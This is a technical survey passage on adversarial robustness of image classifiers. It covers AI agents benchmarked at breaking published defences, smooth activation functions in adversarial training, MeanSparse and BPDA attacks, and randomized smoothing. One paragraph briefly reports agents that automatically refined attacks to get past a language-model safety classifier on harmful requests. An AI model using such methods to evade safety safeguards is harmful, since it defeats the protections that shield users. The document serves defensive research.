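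The agents did worse on most other published code. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best single agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 implementations. Its progress shows where it ran into trouble:

| Stage | Implementations completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful FGSM attack | 13 |
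| Carry out a successful iterative attack | 11 |

Old software was a major obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow library. The agents also never found a remedy for gradients that existed but pointed in useless directions. The researchers had helped the agents by dividing the task into these four stages. Without this structure, even the best model broke only three defences after repeated attempts to correct its own code.

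Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report better results in the final version, from July 2025, where a combination of agents broke 37% of the published implementations and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4, the best single model they name for published code, broke 30%.

There seem to be no published scores on this benchmark for models released in 2026. Current models are much better at programming, so 37% probably understates what they could do. Work in a neighbouring field also suggests this. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly revised and tested attacks on language models without human involvement. Against one safety model, their new attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time on harmful requests held back for testing, compared with at most 50% for existing methods.

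The benchmark does not include JumpReLU, saturating networks or bounded ReLU, so even a perfect score on it would leave JumpReLU without an adaptive test. But in the March 2025 experiments, an agent's attack on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 on average, depending on the model. This makes testing neglected defences far cheaper than when researchers had to design every attack by hand.

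## Smooth replacements for ReLU in adversarial training

Activation functions that interfere with an attacker's gradients, such as k-winners-take-all, also weaken adversarial training, because the attack used in training finds only weak adversarial examples. Several groups have therefore looked for activation functions that make gradients more informative.

ReLU's gradients are usable, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 as the input passes zero. Suppose a unit has an input of −0.05 and an attack raises it by 0.15. The output rises from 0 to 0.10, but the gradient doesn't reflect this change because the slope at −0.05 is 0. A smooth function changes its slope gradually, so units just below zero still contribute to the gradient.

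### Softplus, SiLU and GELU

Three common smooth functions resemble ReLU for large inputs:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(z)=\ln(1+e^{z}),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. SiLU is also known as Swish. Softplus has an adjustable version, $\frac1\alpha\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})$, which approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. The table compares the slopes:

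| Input | ReLU | Softplus | Softplus, α = 10 | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.08 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.08 |

With $\alpha=10$, softplus is almost indistinguishable from ReLU at −1 and 1 but still gives the unit at −0.05 a slope of 0.38.

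### Smooth adversarial training on ImageNet

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the abrupt change in ReLU's slope weakens adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against single-step PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 4/255, then tested it against 200-step attacks with the same limit.

Adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to alter the image and then to update the weights. To separate the two uses, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU in the forward pass but calculated some of the gradients with the derivative of softplus at $\alpha=10$. The substitution helps the defender here, although BPDA uses the same kind to attack defences.

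| Softplus slope used for | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| The training attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| The weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Better gradients for the weight updates accounted for more of the gain than better gradients for the attack. The better attack gradients also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by half a point, a common effect of harder training examples. Xie and colleagues confirmed that the softplus slope made a one-step attack stronger, lowering an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 16.9% to 12.9% and an adversarially trained network's from 48.7% to 48.0%.

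Extra computation during training did not make up for the abrupt change in ReLU's gradient at zero. Adding a second PGD step raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Training for twice as long raised accuracy on unaltered images by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

The full method, smooth adversarial training, uses the smooth function throughout the network. Softplus with $\alpha=10$ reached 38.7% accuracy under PGD. SiLU did best, with 42.3% under PGD and 69.7% on unaltered images. Its robust accuracy was 9.3 points higher than ReLU's, and its accuracy on unaltered images was no lower.

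Smooth functions also differ from ReLU by giving non-zero outputs for negative inputs. To check whether this explained the gain, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is exactly zero for negative inputs and smooth everywhere. It reached 40.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on those non-zero outputs.

ELU provides further evidence that smoothness matters. It equals $z$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^z-1)$ for negative ones, so its slope is $\alpha$ just below zero and 1 above it, which makes it smooth only when $\alpha=1$. Robust accuracy was 41.1% at $\alpha=1$ and fell to 33.2% at $\alpha=2$. CELU, a variant that stays smooth for every $\alpha$, lost at most half a percentage point over the same range.

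The gain is unlikely to come from gradient masking, since smooth functions also give the attacker better gradients. The SiLU network's accuracy fell from 48.7% under 5 PGD steps to 42.7% under 50 and 42.3% under 200, so the attack had nearly converged. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the attack fooled the network on every image. However, Xie and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on ImageNet, and it might have lowered these figures somewhat.

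Xie and colleagues did use AutoAttack for a short test on CIFAR-10, where the results were less consistent than on ImageNet. In a ResNet-18, softplus improved on ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7, but ELU and SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, did significantly worse than ReLU. They also made the network harder to train, with error rates on the training images 4.1 points higher than ReLU's for SiLU and 10.6 points higher for ELU. Xie and colleagues left the reason for later work.

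### RCR-AF, a softplus with limits

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, proposed a function with two adjustable parameters:

$$R(z)=\frac1\alpha\ln\big(1+e^{-\alpha z}\big)+z,\qquad z\ \text{clipped to}\ \Big[-\frac{\gamma}{\alpha},\,\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\Big]$$

Without the clipping, RCR-AF is the adjustable softplus in another form, because $\ln(1+e^{-\alpha z})+\alpha z=\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})$. Yu, Wang and colleagues kept $\gamma$ at about 66.7, so with $\alpha=36$ the clipping stops the output from exceeding about 1.85. RCR-AF therefore resembles a smooth version of bounded ReLU, but here it is used with adversarial training.

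ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with RCR-AF reached 51.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at $\alpha=36$, compared with 49.82% for ReLU, 49.36% for GELU and 47.45% for SiLU. The comparison somewhat favours RCR-AF, because its score is the best from a sweep of $\alpha$ between 5 and 50, with one run per setting, while each of the other scores is the best of three runs. Choosing the highest of many test scores tends to pick a lucky run, so part of the 2.1-point gain over ReLU may be chance.

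The argument for the cap relies on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels. A lower value gives a better guarantee that performance on the training images will carry over to new ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on this complexity and show that clipping reduces it, partly because the function's steepest slope is then below 1. But with their value of $\gamma$, that slope is only about $10^{-29}$ below 1, so any useful reduction must come from the cap on the outputs.

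The bound also keeps falling as $\alpha$ rises, but in ordinary training, accuracy on unaltered images peaked at $\alpha=43$ and declined noticeably above 50. A designer therefore cannot use the bound to choose $\alpha$. The experiments also cannot separate the effect of the cap from that of the smoothing, because raising $\alpha$ with $\gamma$ fixed both lowers the cap and sharpens the bend at zero.

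### How sharply the slope should change

Three of the four researchers then studied the sharpness of the bend without the cap, in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026). They measured sharpness by the function's maximum second derivative, which is the fastest rate at which its slope changes. This is 0.25 for ordinary softplus, 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU. It is effectively infinite for ReLU, whose slope changes all at once.

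They used three families of functions, each with a parameter $\alpha$ that sets the sharpness. The maximum second derivative is $\alpha/4$ for the adjustable softplus, $\alpha/2$ for the adjustable SiLU, $z/(1+e^{-\alpha z})$, and $\alpha$ for a more complicated third function, which they obtained by multiplying the slope of the adjustable SiLU by $z$.

For each family and each whole number $\alpha$ from 1 to 50, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training that uses more varied versions of the training images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. The three families gave quite different results at the same $\alpha$, but nearly the same results at the same maximum second derivative, as long as it was below 15. Robust accuracy rose until this maximum reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then declined.

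The next table compares functions with a maximum of 7 with some standard ones:

| Function | Maximum second derivative | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Adjustable softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Adjustable SiLU, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

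The best function beat ReLU by 3.4 points on attacked images and 2.0 on unaltered ones. The ReLU network may be a slightly weak baseline, since DAJAT's ResNet-18 entry on RobustBench scores 52.48%. The best function's 54.79% is still a good result for a ResNet-18 trained without extra images, and it is about two points above the best distilled students of the same size.

Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between neighbouring values of $\alpha$ mean little. The overall pattern is more convincing because it also appeared with TRADES and another training method, with a WideResNet-28-10, and on CIFAR-100. The best RCR-AF result also fits the pattern, since $\alpha=36$ gives a maximum second derivative of 9. The adjustable softplus did well without a cap, so RCR-AF's gain is more likely to come from smoothing than from its cap.

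Yu, Su and Zhu explain the decline above 10 by the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. If the loss curves sharply, a small change in the weights alters it considerably, and other researchers have linked such sharp minima to worse performance on new images. For a network with one hidden layer, output $f$, target $y$ and a squared-error loss, the second derivative with respect to a first-layer weight is

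$$\big(W\sigma'(z)\,x\big)^2+(f-y)\,W\sigma''(z)\,x^2$$

where $x$ is the value that the weight multiplies, $z$ is the unit's input, $\sigma$ is the activation function and $W$ is the weight on the unit's output. The activation's second derivative, $\sigma''$, appears in the last term, multiplied by the network's current error. A sharper bend can therefore make the loss curve more sharply, especially in adversarial training, where errors stay large.

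In their measurements, the curvature over all the weights was lowest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. That agrees with the robustness results, but the networks in this test were not trained adversarially. The formula does not explain why curvature rose again below 4, where the last term should shrink. Yu, Su and Zhu suggest that functions with such a gentle bend are too close to linear for the network to learn well, and accuracy on unaltered images did fall in that range.

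The best range for $\alpha$, 4 to 10, probably depends on the scale of the values inside the network. Multiplying a unit's input by 10 and dividing its output by 10 turns an adjustable softplus with $\alpha=3$ into one with $\alpha=30$. A network whose units usually receive larger or smaller inputs could therefore have a different best range.

The ImageNet results also suggest that the range is not universal. Ordinary SiLU, with a maximum of 0.5, beat softplus with $\alpha=10$, which has a maximum of 2.5. If more sharpness always helped below 4, softplus should have done better. Yu, Su and Zhu did not test ImageNet, but their CIFAR-10 results suggest that SiLU may have performed poorly on that dataset in the 2020 test because its bend is too gentle.

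### Eleven activations under FGSM

*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (December 2025) tested eleven activation functions, and ReLU performed best. The ReLU network reached 67.96% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.85% for the SiLU network. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on PGD images and noisy images with smoothed labels.

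The only attack in this comparison was FGSM at 8/255, and the test then added random noise to the attacked images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 can disrupt a carefully chosen change of at most 0.03 per value, and an attacker who anticipated the noise would average over it. ResNet-18s trained without extra images score about 50% to 55% under AutoAttack, so the 67.96% score is probably due more to the test than to ReLU.

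The ranking also changed with the details of training:

| Activation | Fixed learning rate | Decaying learning rate | Stronger training attack, 14 steps | Stronger training attack, 21 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 67.96% | 50.67% | 54.94% | 54.36% |
| Softplus | 49.72% | 58.86% | 49.19% | 55.92% |
| CELU | 42.02% | 57.64% | 63.86% | 61.35% |
| SiLU | 38.85% | 45.45% | 40.77% | 43.95% |
| Randomised leaky ReLU | 67.00% | 57.60% | 55.67% | 39.28% |

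The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. When it decayed during training, ReLU lost 17 points and softplus gained 9, which put softplus ahead. Randomised leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small random slope during training, lost 16 points when the training attack went from 14 steps to 21. Such large swings make it hard to attribute any one result to the activation function.

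*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a large drop in accuracy from FGSM to a stronger attack as a sign of gradient masking. The comparison of eleven activations did not include a stronger attack, so it cannot rule out masking. The same paper's experiments with federated learning, in which several computers each train on their own data, give some reason for concern. One network scored 66.23% on unaltered images but 77% under PGD. An attack that works cannot raise accuracy on the same images, so either PGD failed or the two figures come from different samples. The AutoAttack results are better evidence of how activations affect robustness, and in them a well-chosen smooth function beats ReLU by two or three points.

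### MeanSparse and its adaptive test

MeanSparse (2024) leaves adversarial training unchanged and alters the finished network. It adds an operation alongside the activation functions that removes small variations around the average. For a value $z$ in a channel with mean $\mu$ over the training images and a threshold $\tau$, the operation is

$$M(z)=\begin{cases}\mu, & |z-\mu|\le\tau\\ z, & |z-\mu|>\tau\end{cases}$$

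With $\mu=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, inputs of 0.45 and 0.58 both become 0.5, while 0.62 passes unchanged. The designer sets the threshold $\tau$ low enough to preserve most of the network's accuracy on unattacked images, hoping that many of the small variations it removes come from an attacker.

Like JumpReLU, this function has a flat section next to a jump. If an attack moves the input from 0.59 to 0.61, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.61, but the gradient at 0.59 is zero. An attacker can get around this with BPDA, which replaces the flat section with a sloping function when computing gradients.

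RobustBench now lists results from such a test, which used BPDA with both of AutoAttack's versions of PGD. RobustBench gives a similar result for CIFAR-100:

| Underlying network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

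In all three cases the gain disappeared and accuracy fell below that of the unmodified network. The deficits of 0.4 and 0.6 points are small enough that they might only reflect the additional attacks, but the RaWideResNet's deficit of 2.1 points suggests that MeanSparse made that network easier to fool.

The 75.28% that tops Bunzel's CIFAR-10 ranking is the accuracy under AutoAttack of the network with MeanSparse. Under the best known attacks, the underlying network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained has the highest accuracy, at 73.71%, and RobustBench now ranks it first.

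The leaderboard is meant to exclude defences that only obstruct attacks, but it had accepted MeanSparse. According to the *RobustBench* package page, a network must generally have non-zero gradients, make no random choices when classifying and contain no optimisation loop. MeanSparse can meet all three conditions because values outside the band still pass on their gradients. Its flat sections still made AutoAttack overestimate robustness by about two to three points, which is as much as many proposed activation functions gain over ReLU. Softplus and similar functions are much less prone to this problem because they have no jumps.

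### Compared with more data and larger networks

On CIFAR-10, extra training images and larger networks have had more effect than activation functions. The next table gives accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255. In the RobustBench rows, both networks come from the same research project:

| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU to RCR-AF, ResNet-18 | 49.82% | 51.96% | 2.1 |
| ReLU to adjustable SiLU, ResNet-18 | 51.37% | 54.79% | 3.4 |
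| Extra training images, WideResNet-70-16 (RobustBench) | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.7 |
| PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16, both with 100 million synthetic images (RobustBench) | 58.50% | 66.10% | 7.6 |

The quality of the extra images matters as well as their number. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on 100 million synthetic images scores 63.38% on the leaderboard, while another network of the same size, trained on 20 million images from better generators, scores 67.31%. The two projects may have differed in other ways, but the gap is larger than any gain in the table from changing the activation.

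On ImageNet, the activation function had a larger effect. Xie and colleagues trained several enlarged versions of ResNet-50 with ReLU and with SiLU. The table gives accuracy under 200-step PGD at 4/255:

| Network | ReLU | SiLU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0% | 42.3% | 9.3 |
| Three times as deep | 39.4% | 46.0% | 6.6 |
| Four times as wide | 36.7% | 45.1% | 8.4 |
| Larger images (380 pixels) | 36.9% | 44.1% | 7.2 |
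| All three changes | 46.3% | 51.2% | 4.9 |

Replacing ReLU in the original ResNet-50 helped more than any one of the three enlargements, but less than all three together. SiLU's advantage was smallest in the largest network, so the 9.3-point gain in ResNet-50 may overstate the benefit of a smooth function in a much larger network. These networks trained against only one PGD step, and the difference might change with a stronger training attack.

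Training at larger scale later produced much better results. The best network that Xie and colleagues trained, a large EfficientNet with SiLU, reached 58.6% accuracy under PGD. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter network trained on a dataset of a billion images.

Changing the activation function takes much less computation. In ordinary training of a ResNet-18, Yu, Su and Zhu found that the adjustable softplus took 7% longer than ReLU and used about a third more memory, while the adjustable SiLU took 18% longer and used about 70% more. The third function, which is more complicated, took 51% longer and used three times the memory, with no gain in robustness over the other two.

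## Training on noisy images, with and without noise at prediction

Zantedeschi and colleagues trained networks on noisy images but added no noise at prediction. Carlini and Wagner fooled such a network on CIFAR-10 with changes about a quarter as long as its training noise. A network can learn to ignore a large random change and still fail against a much smaller deliberate one because of the geometry of random noise. Randomized smoothing, which also adds noise at prediction, uses the same geometry to prove that small changes cannot alter the result.

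### Long noise with a narrow spread

Adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of an image's $d$ values moves the image an L2 distance of about $\sigma\sqrt d$. For the 2017 noise on CIFAR-10 ($\sigma=0.05$ and $d=3072$), this distance is about 2.8.

An attacker looks for the direction that leads most quickly to a wrong class. The noise's component along any fixed direction is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $d$ is. Noise of length 2.8 therefore typically moves the image only about 0.05 towards or away from that class, with nearly all of its length in the other 3,071 directions.

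If the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at a distance $r$ from the image, a noisy copy crosses it only when the component towards the boundary exceeds $r$. The share of copies that stay on the correct side is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac r\sigma\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal probability that also appears in GELU, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The next table shows how far away the boundary must be for a network to classify a given share of noisy copies correctly:

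| Copies classified correctly | Distance for σ = 0.05 | Distance for σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 99.9% | 0.15 | 0.77 |

With $\sigma=0.05$, a network can classify 99.9% of the noisy copies correctly even if the boundary is only 0.15 away. The undefended CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked had an average adversarial distance of 0.56, more than eleven standard deviations of the noise. Fewer than one noisy copy in $10^{28}$ would cross a flat boundary at that distance, so training on the noise would have almost nothing to correct.

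Training on noise has a little more effect on a real network than a flat boundary at 0.56 would suggest. That figure is an average distance to a randomly chosen wrong class, so the nearest boundary is usually closer. Boundaries also curve, so noise can cross them in more places. This may be why training on noise raised the average distance to 0.66. But $\sigma$ would have to be about 0.24, nearly five times the level used, before 99% accuracy on noisy copies required a flat boundary to be as far away as 0.56.

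Drawing more noisy copies does not change this. In *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019) point out that high-dimensional noise requires very many samples, and that strong noise can harm accuracy on clean images. They replaced the samples with a formula. If the input to a ReLU is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, its average output is

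$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/s)+s\,\varphi(\mu/s)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. They used this to approximate a network's average output under noise, and penalised the network when that average did not match the label. In most of their experiments, this improved robustness to noise more than enlarging the training set 3 to 21 times with noisy copies. It removes the sampling error, but the network still trains against average noise, not the worst direction.

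### Recent tests of noise training

Training on noisy images works well against noise. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (January 2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, blur or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They varied the share of altered training images from 0% to 100% and repeated each experiment ten times.

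A network trained only on clean images had about 25% accuracy under the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, which altered 20% of the pixels. When 10% to 20% of the training images contained the same noise, accuracy rose to about 91%, with little loss on clean images. For the strongest blur, accuracy rose from about 20% to above 80%. Most of the benefit came from the first 5% to 10% of altered images.

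Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues did not test any adversarial attack, and the flat-boundary calculation shows why their results cannot replace such a test. They also tested each network on the kind of corruption it had trained on, so the results provide little evidence about robustness to other kinds.

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, compared different shapes of noise in a small network under attack. They added the noise to the values after the second convolutional layer and retrained the later layers. "Unstructured" noise has the same spread in every direction. For "structured" noise, they measured the directions in which attacks or other changes to the images shifted the layer's values, and gave the noise more spread in those directions.

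The geometry suggests that this should help. Suppose a layer has 100 directions and the noise has a variance of 1 in each. Putting half of the total variance into one direction raises the standard deviation there from 1 to $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7, without changing the total variance. Training then has to push the boundary much further away in that direction.

The experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives accuracy under three attacks with a limit of 0.16 and under four common image corruptions. AutoPGD and Square are both part of AutoAttack:

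| Change to the test images | No noise | Unstructured noise | Structured noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 0% | 4% | 33% |
| PGD | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| Square (black-box) | 6% | 59% | 75% |
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 64% |
| Snow | 50% | 49% | 79% |
| Gaussian noise | 59% | 62% | 82% |
| Elastic distortion | 79% | 79% | 77% |

Unstructured noise barely helped against AutoPGD and did nothing against motion blur or snow. Structured noise did far better, but Preble and colleagues had shaped it using the same kind of change they then tested, which gave it an advantage. This hardly mattered for attacks, since noise shaped by one white-box attack worked about equally well against the others. But for most of the corruptions, noise shaped by a different corruption gave little or no benefit.

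Gaussian noise on the images themselves, in training and at prediction, generally protected the network better than structured noise against weak and moderate attacks, and worse against strong ones. Adversarial training worked better than structured noise. Under PGD with a limit of 0.1, the adversarially trained network scored 74% and the one with structured noise scored 57%. The 57% may be too high, because an attacker who averaged over the noise might do more damage.

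### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing also combines noise in training with noise at prediction, but it comes with a proof. The standard version is due to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender trains a network $f$ on noisy images, then classifies many noisy copies of each new image and takes the most common answer. In the ideal case, with unlimited copies, this gives the smoothed classifier

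$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $f$ assigns noisy copies of an image to class A with probability $p_A$, and to the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Then $g$ predicts class A for every image within an L2 distance of

$$R=\frac\sigma2\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

This distance is the certified radius. If the defender knows only $p_A$, the runner-up's probability can be at most $1-p_A$, and the formula becomes $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.9$, the radius is $0.25\times1.28=0.32$. If the defender also knows that no other class gets more than 5% of the copies, the radius rises to 0.37.

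The simpler formula is the one for the flat boundary, and the proof explains why. Take two classes and a fixed change $\delta$. The defender knows how often $f$ chooses class A for noisy copies of $x$, and needs to know whether it still does so more than half the time for noisy copies of $x+\delta$. The proof looks for the least favourable $f$ that fits the known probability:

1. Both sets of copies can land on any point $z$, but with different densities. Moving the centre from $x$ to $x+\delta$ multiplies the density at $z$ by a factor that depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$.
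2. The least favourable $f$ assigns class A to the points where this factor is smallest, since those points lose the most weight when the image moves. These points fill one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.
3. To give class A a probability of $p_A$ around $x$, the boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$.
4. Around $x+\delta$, the probability of class A is then $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. This is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

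In the example with $p_A=0.9$, a change of length 0.2 could lower the probability of class A to 0.68, and one of length 0.32 could lower it to 0.5. The probability cannot fall below these values for any $f$ that assigns 90% of the original image's copies to class A.

The proof does not depend on the network's architecture, activation functions or gradients. Gradient masking therefore cannot inflate the result, and no adaptive attack within the radius can change the prediction. Earlier work had proved weaker guarantees for the same procedure. Cohen and colleagues showed that their guarantee cannot be improved without more information about $f$, because for any change to the image larger than the radius, some network with the same probabilities would give a different prediction.

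For a particular network, the true safe distance can be much larger than the radius the formula certifies. In one constructed one-dimensional example, the smoothed prediction never changes, but the formula certifies only a tiny radius.

Their result can also be stated as a Lipschitz bound: $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of L2 distance. Unlike a bound from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, this one is small and does not depend on the layers.

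### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the leading class, then another 100,000 to count how often that class comes up. They use the count to calculate a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and put this bound into the formula. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains and certifies nothing. For any one image, the chance that the procedure reports too large a radius is at most 0.1%.

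The number of copies limits the radius even when every copy gets the same answer. With $n$ unanimous copies, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/n}$:

| Unanimous copies | Lower bound on the probability | Certified radius for σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the last. Certifying larger radii in practice therefore requires stronger noise.

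Predicting a class without certifying it takes fewer copies. The defender compares the counts of the two leading classes and abstains if the difference could easily be chance. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 reduced abstentions from 12% of images to 4% to 1% and raised accuracy from 65% to 68% to 69%. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were therefore on images that the smoothed classifier would have got wrong.

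A change just short of the certified radius cannot make the smoothed classifier choose a wrong class, but it may bring the vote close to a tie and make the procedure abstain. This matters wherever a refusal to answer is itself harmful. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin.

### Why the network still has to train on noise

The guarantee holds for any network, but it is useless if the network cannot classify noisy images. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has an L2 length of about 14. An ordinary network is not trained on images that far from clean ones, so its predictions may be nearly arbitrary. To certify a radius of 0.5 at this noise level, the network must classify about 97.7% of an image's noisy copies correctly.

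In 2017, Gaussian data augmentation had to make the network resist attacks directly, but in randomized smoothing it only has to make the network good at classifying noisy images, because the vote turns that ability into a guarantee. Cohen and colleagues got the best results when the training and prediction noise had the same strength. Too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

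The strength of the noise sets a trade-off, which their CIFAR-10 results show. The first column of figures gives accuracy on unaltered images, and the others give certified accuracy at each L2 radius:

| Noise | Unaltered | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
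| σ = 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% |

The zeros for the two weakest noise levels come from the limit on the number of copies. With $\sigma=0.25$ and 100,000 copies, no image can get a radius above 0.95.

### Cleaning the noise with a diffusion model

Later methods improved on these results mainly by making networks better at classifying noisy images. SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier. It raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 from 43% to 57.6% without extra data.

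Another approach is to remove the noise before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) does this with diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove Gaussian noise from pictures. They therefore need no further training for smoothing, and an ordinary classifier can process the cleaned copies. The guarantee still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as one network $f$ in the proof.

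A diffusion model expects a noisy image of the form $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is noise with standard deviation 1 and $\alpha_t$ falls as the noise level $t$ rises. The defender picks the level at which

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

and multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. For $\sigma=0.5$ this gives $\alpha_t=0.8$. To generate a picture, a diffusion model usually takes hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, which was far quicker and also gave higher accuracy. They suggest that further steps add new noise and can only destroy information about the original image.

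Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, dealt with the errors that the denoiser leaves behind. When it misjudges the noise, the cleaned image differs from the original by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,(\eta-\hat\eta)$$

where $\hat\eta$ is its estimate of the noise $\eta$. They search for noise that misleads the classifier after denoising, usually with a single gradient step, and fine-tune the classifier on the results. On ImageNet, fine-tuning the same classifier on randomly chosen noise certified 68% of images at a radius of 0.5, and their method certified 74%.

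The next table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| SmoothAdv, 2019 | 67.4% | 57.6% | 47.8% | 38.3% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The results on ImageNet improved even more:

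| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Ordinary classifiers often score close to 0% under attack at a radius of 0.5. Part of the progress since 2019 comes from larger models and more data. The 2022 CIFAR-10 result, for instance, came from a classifier first trained on a much larger collection of photographs. That extra training, together with the smaller network used in the 2025 experiments, probably explains why the 2022 result is still better at small radii.

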